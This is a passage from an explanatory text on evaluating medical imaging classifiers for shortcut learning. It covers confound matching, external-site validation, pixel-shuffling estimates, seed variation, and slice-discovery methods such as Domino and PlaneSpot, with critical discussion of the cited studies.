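An evaluator who matched only on age and sex would have found almost nothing wrong. The fall to 0.67 is hard to attribute to the patients' symptoms alone, because matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners. Hospitals probably send patients with different complaints to different departments, each with its own scanners.

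With the patient and hospital variables all matched, the classifier did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had been predicting fractures indirectly, through those variables. The 95% interval for its AUC was 0.46 to 0.58, however, so it may have had some small ability to detect fractures directly. Adding the image also improved a model that used the patient and hospital variables, raising its AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. The image may have contributed a little real evidence of fracture, but it may also have filled gaps in the records or carried unrecorded cues.

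The researchers then ran the same test on a hip-fracture model that another group, Gale and colleagues, had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random sample and the fully matched one. Matching therefore doesn't in itself make fractures undetectable, and the New York result reflects that particular classifier, which had only 572 X-rays with fractures to learn from and worked on images shrunk to 299 pixels a side. The Adelaide group had twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% and better labels. Their system also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which removed the edges of the film where markers tend to be, and then classified the cropped image at a resolution of 1,024 pixels.

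The Adelaide model was tested less strictly because its records contained fewer variables to match on. Its score shows that it didn't depend on those variables, but it may have depended on others that weren't recorded.

### The limits of matching

Matching removes a recorded confound and any unrecorded confounds that vary with it. Suppose nobody recorded the tag, but the emergency department tags every film and no other department does. Matching on department then balances the tag too. But if staff in every department tag the patients they are worried about, matching on department leaves the tag as predictive as before, and the tag-reading model still scores 90%.

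Matching reduces the sample size. In the tag example, 1,000 images become 200, and the margin of error around an accuracy of 90% grows from about two points to about four. If the tag appeared on every diseased image and no healthy one, there would be no matched pairs. Hospitals with far more healthy cases than diseased ones lose less precision, because the number of diseased cases usually limits precision and the evaluator can keep all the diseased cases.

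Matching can also make the test harder, because it selects the healthy patients who most resemble the sick, and their images may be more difficult to read. In New York, the average age was 67 in the random sample and 74 in the fully matched one. Age can't explain much of the fall in AUC there, since the set matched on age and sex had an average age of 75 and an AUC of 0.76. But an evaluator should check for such effects before attributing a fall in AUC to a shortcut.

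Some of the evidence that matching removes, such as the patient's age, may be legitimate. Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether a model should use it depends on how people will use the model. A system that makes the decision alone can benefit from patient and process variables. But a radiologist who already knows the patient's age and symptoms, and treats the model's score as separate evidence, will count the same facts twice. The researchers simulated this with a formula that treats the score and the patient variables as independent. Because that assumption was wrong, the formula had an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on the image and the patient variables together.

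### Testing at a new hospital

An evaluator with data from another hospital relies less on the records. The scanners, the staff and their habits differ, so many correlations no longer hold, including ones nobody has thought of.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known example, the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

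| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The pooled figure is higher than either because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones were, so a model can raise its pooled AUC considerably by scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites.

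Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore came from losing an advantage that had nothing to do with lungs. The model did about as well in Indiana as it had within each hospital that supplied its training data.

To test this explanation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. Since nothing else changed, the difference in prevalence must have inflated the AUC on pooled data. Its harm to performance in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

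Training and testing at a single hospital would not have solved the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

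The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Several groups had trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (preprint 2020, journal article 2021) reproduced the approach with 408 positive images, taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Such data can't be matched on source, so the researchers tested their models on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where the models lost half of their predictive performance. Models trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset also did badly, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

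Current models still lose accuracy at new sites. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a standard network for detecting tuberculosis was nearly perfect on held-out X-rays from the same source as its training data and much less accurate on two external groups of patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers six recent models tested on both internal and external data, and all six did at least slightly worse on the external data. Specificity often fell the most.

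*Finding Holes* reports a clear example of that pattern, in a model that looks for an aggressive growth pattern in prostate tissue.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 90% |
| Specificity | 93% | 70% |

The model's AUC and sensitivity look reasonable at the new sites, but its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 30%. A hospital using the model would notice the extra false positives first.

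### What a drop leaves open

A drop in performance at a new site shows that something failed to transfer, but not what. Harder cases or different labels can cause the drop, just as they can cause gaps between subgroups. Zech and colleagues point out that performance can even improve at a new site, for instance if the internal labels are noisy and a doctor has picked clear examples for the external set.

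DeGrave and colleagues tried to rule out some other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The positive images from scientific papers probably showed obvious signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the Spanish positives might include people whose lungs looked normal. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

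This kind of elimination can also rule out an obvious explanation. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) tested a model from a single site on clips from many sources, some recorded with a differently shaped ultrasound probe, and its performance dropped. Performance was still far below the original figure when the researchers kept only clips from the familiar probe type, so the unfamiliar probe alone did not explain the drop.

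*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compared chest X-ray models on images from two centres, and warns against attributing the difference in results to the centre alone. Scoliosis accounted for 80% of the 305 images from the internal centre. The organisers had also enriched the external set by searching reports for likely cases and having radiologists confirm them. Because the two sets differed in several ways, comparing their average results can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

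A model's performance can drop even on new data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on its original test data and 0.67 on another dataset from the same institution. The second dataset included nearly a year of later X-rays, but the difference in dates is only one possible reason for the drop.

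Good results at a new site are not conclusive either, because the site may share the confound. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse, and do well at many hospitals. It would then miss patients who don't have a tube yet, and they most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a shortcut may also explain some of the performance their models retained in Spain. They conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the models' performance. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure the share directly.

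Results at one new site also do little to predict results at the next. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* compares nine deep-learning models that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings. Their internal AUCs were all between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their external results varied far more and differed between the two external datasets.

With pretrained models, the evaluator must also check whether the developers have already used data from the new site. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* tested one model, CheXficient, on a dataset that its developers had already used, so the test wasn't independent. For several other models, there was no record of whether the developers had used the test images.

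### Estimating the drop without a new site

Many evaluators have no external data. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose estimating external performance from the original dataset alone. They assume that shortcuts don't depend on an image's structure, meaning the shapes and where they are. Doctors read an X-ray by that structure, but differences between scanners often alter the overall mix of light and dark, which a network can detect without it.

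The researchers shuffle the pixels within every image at random, which turns an X-ray into grey static. All that remains is how many pixels there are of each brightness. They then train a fresh model on the shuffled images, with a new shuffle on each pass through the data. If it still predicts the disease, the brightness values must contain a cue. The estimate is

*P*(estimated) = *P*(source) − *P*(shuffled) + 0.5

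where *P*(source) is the AUC of the normal model on an ordinary test set and *P*(shuffled) is the AUC of the model trained on static. The formula subtracts whatever the second model achieves above chance. The same procedure works for other kinds of data. In written hospital notes, for example, the researchers shuffled the words and the letters within them.

They tested the formula on 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients. Some of the results are below (small discrepancies are due to rounding).

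| Data | Source | Shuffled | Estimated | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, trained in Boston, tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, trained at Stanford, tested in Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
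| Hospital discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In the shuffled column, a model given only static detected lung disease in CT scans with an AUC of 0.85. The shuffled models had an average AUC of 0.52 on shuffled data from other hospitals, so almost none of this ability carried over.

The formula's estimate was closer to the real external result than the ordinary test score was in 8 of 11 comparisons. It was further away in two, both with models trained on the Stanford X-rays, where the true drop was small. Ong Ly and colleagues report an average error of 4 points, but this lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. The average absolute error is about 5 points, and the error on heart traces is 18. All the external AUCs were between 0.58 and 0.77, so someone who knew to guess 0.70 every time would have been off by about 6 points on average. The estimates are more useful than that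 comparison suggests because, apart from the heart traces, they tend to be low where the real results were low.

A more basic problem is that the shuffled model shows which cues are available, but the formula works only if the normal model uses them. In the tag example, suppose a tag's bright pixels are still detectable after shuffling, so the shuffled model reaches an AUC of 0.90. For the tag-reading model, the formula gives 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.5 = 0.50, which is correct. The lung-reading model comes from the same data and has the same test score, so it also gets 0.50, which is far too low. Ong Ly and colleagues mention this as one reason their method tends to underestimate.

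Brightness can also carry real medical information. Obesity, for instance, raises the risk of an enlarged heart and changes the brightness of an X-ray. A purely structural cue, such as the patient's position, may leave the brightness values unchanged. Shuffling then destroys the cue, and the estimate is too optimistic. For such cases the researchers suggest other ways to remove the medical evidence, such as masking the lungs.

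### Retraining with different seeds

Another approach is to retrain the same model and see whether the copies agree. D'Amour and colleagues trained several versions of a model that differed only in the random seed, confirmed that they scored nearly the same on an ordinary test, and then compared them on stress tests, including tests on individual strata. The evaluator looks for strata where the versions differ more than they do overall, even if their average performance there is good.

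One experiment used ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training data came from four types of camera, and the researchers held back 287 images from a fifth. The AUCs of the ten versions varied more on the fifth camera than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set. Smaller samples produce more variation, but this probably does not explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). The calibration curves of two of the versions were nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the fifth.

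In a similar experiment, researchers tested ten versions of a model that classified skin conditions. They split the results by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). To account for sample size, they shuffled the skin types among the images many times and measured how much the versions differed in these random groups.

| Skin type | Images | *p*-value for the extra variation |
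|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV stands out, and only weakly. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a *p*-value of at most 0.0125. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it is best taken as a reason to collect more images of type IV skin.

The effect is much larger in ordinary photographs. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Accuracy on the usual test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

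Disagreement of this kind points to a cue whose use the ordinary test does not constrain. If the copies had all learned the same rule, they would treat images from a new camera in much the same way. When they differ, the pipeline is underspecified, and the new camera has separated cues that used to occur together. An evaluator can discover this without knowing what the cues are.

Retrained copies may disagree on a stratum even when no shortcut is involved, because its images are blurred or ambiguous and small differences between copies change the outcome. Agreement is even less informative. If a shortcut raises the ordinary test score, as the ink on skin lesions may have done, training will favour it under every seed, and all the copies will make the same mistake. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative because changing the seed explores only some of the models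 that would have passed the test.

Looking at the individual images on which copies disagree can also help reveal a shortcut. Suppose one copy relies on the tag, another relies on the lungs, and the second copy's errors are unrelated to the tag. Both score 90% on the 1,000 X-rays. They disagree on 90 of the 100 images where the tag contradicts the disease, and on another 90 where the tag is right and the second copy is wrong. The tag therefore contradicts the disease in half of the 180 disputed images, compared with a tenth of the test set, so a person who looks through them is much more likely to notice the tag.

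## Finding unlabelled subgroups where a model fails

Someone who looks through a model's errors may notice a cue that no database records. A radiologist found a well-known medical shortcut this way, and *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured its effect. Hidden stratification is common in medicine because one label often covers several conditions that look different. "Lung cancer", for example, covers tumours of different density in different parts of the lung, and a model can do badly on one type without much effect on its overall score.

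### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The model detected 14 conditions in the NIH's public collection of chest X-rays. One was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model might detect the chest drain used to treat it instead of the disease. The radiologist reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain, which made an ordinary stratified evaluation possible.

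The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Of the positive results, 90% were correct with a drain and 60% without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated cases, which can be fatal, than on treated ones, which are usually harmless.

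The drain may not explain the whole difference. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the labels to be more accurate for images with drains, which would raise the AUC for that group even if the model ignored the drain.

Hidden stratification doesn't always involve a shortcut. The hip-fracture model from Adelaide kept its AUC of 0.99 after matching. It found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of the rarer cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. These fractures were probably just harder to see or too rare for the model to learn well.

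Both ways of finding such subgroups by hand have drawbacks. Specialists can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test set, as the researchers did for the hip fractures, but this is slow and covers only the subtypes they think of. Reviewing errors is quicker and can reveal subgroups nobody anticipated, but the reviewer has to notice what the errors have in common, and a rare subgroup may contribute only a few.

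The researchers therefore tried clustering. They took the numbers that the network calculates for each image just before its final output and applied k-means, which divides points into *k* groups so that each point is closest to the average of its own group. Among the pneumothorax images, only 17% of those in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. The same method failed on X-rays of the hand, arm and shoulder, where the model did badly on degenerative joint disease. That condition made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, too small a difference to notice.

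### How Domino finds slices

K-means forms clusters without using the model's errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes them in the clustering, and much of the later work on slice discovery uses or adapts its method.

1. Convert each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Domino uses a separate pretrained network for this instead of the model under test. For photographs it uses CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to give a picture and its description similar embeddings. For X-rays, the researchers trained networks in the same way on films and radiologists' reports.
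2. If the embedding is long, compress it to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most.
3. Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group, or slice, has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model outputs.
4. Fit 25 slices and keep those where the mix of outputs differs most from the mix of true labels.
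5. Search a large collection of phrases for the one that best describes each slice.

The third step chooses the slices that maximise

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*S*ⱼ) · *P*(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) · *P*(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)ᵞ · *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)ᵞ

The outer sum runs over the images *i* and the inner one over the slices *j*. *P*(*S*ⱼ) is the share of images in slice *j*. The next three terms are the probabilities of the image's embedding *z*ᵢ, its true label *y*ᵢ and the model's output *ŷ*ᵢ within that slice. The embeddings in each slice follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own centre and spread. The symbol φ stands for all the parameters the method estimates, which are the size, centre, spread, label mix and output mix of every slice.

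The exponent γ sets the weight of the labels and outputs relative to the embedding. At γ = 0, the method groups images by appearance alone. The researchers used γ = 10, which gives the labels and outputs a lot of weight. If half of a slice's images have the output "diseased", that output contributes a factor of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, compared with a factor of 1 in a slice where every image has it. The method therefore tends to form slices in which nearly all the images have the same label and the same output, such as a slice of almost all false positives. The researchers advise users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if they contain too few errors.

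The fitting procedure starts with slices that each contain one type of result (true positives, false positives and so on). It then alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each slice and recalculating the slices from those estimates.

To describe a slice, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, which removes what the slice shares with the rest of that class. CLIP gives texts and images comparable embeddings, so Domino can then pick the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains. The phrases came from templates and common words for photographs, and from doctors' reports for X-rays. A cue that doctors never mention, such as a metal token, is therefore unlikely to appear in the description, even if the slice is correct.

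### Tests with planted failures

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases, each with a trained model that did badly on a known subgroup. In some cases the subgroup was rare in the training data, and in others many of its labels were wrong. In the rest, more than half, the researchers planted a shortcut by selecting training data in which a cue was correlated with the label. The failing subgroup was the images where the cue contradicted the label. In the tag example, these would be the 100 images that the tag-reading model gets wrong.

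Domino identified the subgroup in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It chose its descriptions from thousands of phrases, and in tests with photographs and a planted shortcut, its top description was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 41% of cases.

For planted shortcuts in photographs, however, a much simpler method found the subgroup more reliably. It sorts the images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, without clustering. This can work because, when a model relies heavily on one cue, separating its false positives from its false negatives also largely separates them by that cue. For example, all 50 of the tag-reading model's false positives have a tag and none of its 50 false negatives do, so anyone who compares the two groups will see the difference. Clustering is more useful when a model fails for several reasons and the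 errors are mixed together.

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) reports a similar result with chest X-rays. The researchers trained pneumothorax classifiers on data in which medical devices were correlated with the absence of pneumothorax, then used a version of Domino that can also use radiology reports and metadata. On average, 47% of the errors belonged to the planted subgroup. Among the ten images most typical of the best slice, the average share from that subgroup was 57% when the method used only images and 64% when it also used metadata. Even this modest improvement is somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best of up to five slices by comparing them with the planted subgroup, which an evaluator looking for an unknown cue cannot do.

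The words were more informative. The researchers listed the terms that were more common in the reports and metadata of a slice's misclassified images than in those of correctly classified images with the same label. For the planted shortcut, the lists consistently included words such as "tube" and "line". In another experiment, they gave wrong labels to some frontal X-rays, and "portable" came up repeatedly. Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so a radiologist could have worked out the connection.

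*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, a successor to Domino. PlaneSpot uses the tested model's internal representation instead of CLIP's. It compresses this representation to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a small cluster with one or two mistakes doesn't come first.

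The same paper introduces SpotCheck, a test in which models classify artificial pictures of simple shapes by whether they contain a square. The researchers mislabelled chosen groups of training pictures, such as those with both a square and a blue circle, and confirmed that the trained models got almost all pictures in those groups wrong and almost all others right. Because they knew every group on which a model failed, they could also count false discoveries, which is impossible when a model's weaknesses are only partly known. They counted a planted failure as found if one or more slices, each at least 80% inside the failing group, together covered at least 80% of it. They then repeated the test on everyday photographs with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

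| Method | Failures found, artificial pictures | False slices, artificial pictures | Failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the easier criterion, every method found fewer than half of the planted failures in photographs. The methods also performed worse when a model had two or three failures instead of one, partly because they tended to merge several failures into a single slice. Real models probably have many failures. All four methods were worse at finding failures that depended on the square's position in the picture. That is a concern for medical images, since DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position in the frame differed between COVID-19 cases and controls.

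These planted failures come from wrong labels, not shortcuts, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether naturally occurring failures are as easy to find.

Every method in the table also depends on the embedding containing the relevant cue. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so clustering their embeddings may miss subtle differences in how staff acquired an image. This matters less for shortcuts if the embedding comes from the tested model, because a model can't rely on a cue it has discarded. The results in *Domino* fit this. The tested model's representation was clearly worse than CLIP's for finding rare or mislabelled subgroups, but the difference was much smaller for planted shortcuts.

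### Starting from concepts or hypotheses

Domino forms a slice first, then describes it using a separate network whose associations may have little to do with why the tested model failed. Two newer methods use human-readable descriptions earlier in the process.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of properties, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the label from those properties alone. If the label is wrong, the network either got a property wrong or combined the properties incorrectly. For the misclassified images, CB-SLICE finds the properties that would change the output most if altered. It then clusters the errors by the network's predictions for those properties and names each cluster after the properties that define it.

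The researchers tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known failures. In the slice that best matched each failure, between 78% and 100% of the ten most typical images belonged to the failing group. Domino scored between 41% and 86% on the same models. CB-SLICE also produced more specific explanations. One dataset consisted of landbirds and waterbirds, mostly on matching backgrounds. The model mistook some landbirds on water for waterbirds, but it classified about 80% of such pictures correctly, so the background alone didn't explain the errors. In one slice of errors, the model had also mistaken the landbirds for medium-sized birds, about 94% of which were waterbirds in the data. The mistake about size and the watery background together produced the errors.

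But CB-SLICE needs a list of properties with labels for every training image. The list for the bird pictures included the background, and the list for a test with handwritten digits included the planted cue, the colour red. CB-SLICE could therefore select the right cue from a list, which is much easier than discovering one that nobody has named. It would help determine which of many recorded variables a model relies on, but a hospital that had not labelled metal tokens would not find them this way.

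*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to suggest where an object detection model, which locates things in pictures, might fail. A language model lists situations that might be hard, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, describes a sample of the images to add patterns specific to the dataset. It then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each hypothesis. If a hypothesis is right, errors should become more frequent as the score rises. The method sorts the objects by score, fits a line to the errors within a sliding window, and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

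The researchers compared the method with others on a benchmark of 42 failure types, which three specialists had defined by studying the errors of real detectors. For object detection, its precision among the ten most typical examples was 0.73, against 0.63 for the next best method. Before the test, however, the researchers replaced every model error outside these 42 types with the correct answer. This made the scoring clean but removed the miscellaneous errors that would cause false alarms in practice. Using the steepest of many slopes also makes false alarms more likely, since a window may contain as few as five objects. The researchers also tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation, which seems a better choice when a language model has supplied a long list of hypotheses.

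### Large gaps in real medical images

Researchers can plant failures to test whether a method finds them, but when the failures are not known in advance, it is harder to tell whether a slice is meaningful. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared slices with the subgroups evaluators usually report, such as age and sex.

They used two large collections. From CheXpert Plus, a set of chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, they trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 images. From SLICE-3D, a set of photographs of skin lesions, they trained a model to detect cancer and tested it on 68,496 images. They divided each test set into 15 slices with a version of Domino that omits the true labels, so that hospitals could also use it on new patients whose diagnoses are not yet known. The model's predictions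 stayed in the clustering, with a weight of γ = 10 for the X-rays and γ = 50 for the skin lesions. The performance gap of a division *D* is

Δ(*D*) = max *M*(*s*) − min *M*(*s*)

where *M*(*s*) is the accuracy in slice *s*, so the gap is simply the accuracy of the best slice minus that of the worst.

On the X-rays, most slices had around 90% accuracy, but the method consistently found some below 60%. No subgroup based on the recorded attributes did nearly as badly. For the skin lesions, the method found a slice of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers on which the model was only 5% accurate. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that slices can reveal serious failures that the usual subgroups hide. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly argues that clinically relevant failures often don't correspond to the variables developers happen to have.

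The clustering itself may have produced much of the low accuracy. At 5% accuracy, the model was wrong on about 700 of the 738 images. Only 17 were cancers, so at least 680 or so of the 721 harmless lesions must have been false alarms. The slice therefore consists almost entirely of images that the model had flagged as cancer, and the clustering had put a very high weight on the model's predictions. When a disease is rare, most positive results are wrong even if the model is reasonably good, so a slice of positive results will have a low accuracy whatever its images look like.

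A model that performs equally well on every kind of patient can produce the X-ray pattern in the same way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in every subgroup.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "diseased" | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Output "healthy" | 810 | 20 | 98% |

Splitting these patients by the model's output alone gives a gap of 51 points, although there is no hidden subgroup to find. Age and sex cannot produce a gap in this way because they don't depend on the output, so the comparison between slices and recorded attributes is uneven. Bissoto and colleagues found that the gap grew as they raised γ, as one would expect if the predictions caused part of it. With 15 slices, the worst figure will also look bad partly by chance.

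Calculating sensitivity and specificity within each slice would not solve the problem, because in a slice where every output is "diseased", sensitivity is always 100% and specificity always 0%. A better check is to compare the slices with a simple split by output, or to form them from the embeddings alone (γ = 0) and only then measure performance.

Further evidence for these slices comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers added two artificial cues to the chest X-rays, a hospital tag in one corner and bright vertical lines. At the strongest setting, each cue appeared on 80% of the diseased images and 20% of the healthy ones. The researchers treated the lines as a recorded variable and the tag as an unrecorded one. Splitting the results by the lines missed the much larger differences that the tag caused, while the purest slices reproduced the model's true accuracy in the subgroups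 with and without the tag. The method can therefore find a hidden shortcut of this kind. The skin-lesion slices also matched visible features such as colour and size fairly well, which suggests that appearance influenced the grouping. On the ordinary X-rays, the slices did not match any recorded attribute well. These slices may reflect a real but unrecorded cause, or they may largely reflect the model's output, and the published comparison cannot show which.

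### What people conclude from a slice

An evaluator can't do much with a slice until someone works out what its images have in common and whether the model really fails on images of that kind. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They recruited 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning, and used a network that recognises objects in everyday photographs. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 slices, four for each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). For comparison, the researchers prepared 20 random samples of errors.

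Each participant saw 12 of these 60 sets without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, the participant looked at 20 images and described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". This gave 180 hypotheses. To check them, the researchers searched for images that fitted each description, whether or not the model had got them right, and measured its accuracy on those images. They found enough images to test 136 hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general.

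| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Participants did better with slices from either method than with random errors, but only Domino's advantage was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more planted failures than Domino in the SpotCheck tests, so good results on planted failures may not predict how useful a method is to people. But the difference between the two methods in the user study could be due to chance, and results from 15 students looking at images of giraffes may not apply to radiologists reading X-rays.

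Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than the random errors. Earlier researchers had often judged slices by whether their images had an obvious theme, but Johnson and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of the 20 images fitted a description and whether the hypothesis was correct (a correlation of 0.06). When at least 15 of the images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms.

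Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. Everyone who sees this slice will correctly agree that it shows zebras with people, but they may wrongly conclude that the model always fails on such pictures, because the slice leaves out the ones it got right. Methods that cluster only misclassified images, such as CB-SLICE, are particularly prone to this mistake.

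People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three participants saw each slice, and among those from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three described the same group for only 25% and gave different descriptions for 30%. In a hospital, one reader might attribute a slice of X-rays to portable machines, another to elderly patients and a third to poor exposure, and all three descriptions could be true of the images.

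A slice is therefore best used as a source of suspected confounds. Once a reader suggests one, the evaluator can label it in a fresh sample that includes correctly classified images and test it like any recorded variable. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains did much the same, labelling every pneumothorax image in the test set for drains before drawing a conclusion.

### When there are no errors to group

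Slice discovery needs enough errors to reveal a pattern. In the tag example, the tag-reading model's 100 errors fall into two clear groups, so a method such as Domino would have a good chance of separating them. If the tag agreed with the diagnosis in 99% of the images, there would be only ten errors, perhaps five of each type, and a person could easily miss the pattern. Liu and colleagues found that small numbers can be a problem even when the error rate is much higher. In one of their experiments, 60 of the 300 test images belonged to the failing subgroup, and more than half of the runs that used only metadata produced no valid slice.

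A larger test set helps find these subgroups, although it would not change the overall score. If the tag agrees with the diagnosis 99% of the time, 100,000 images from the same hospital will include about 1,000 where the two disagree, which is plenty to cluster.

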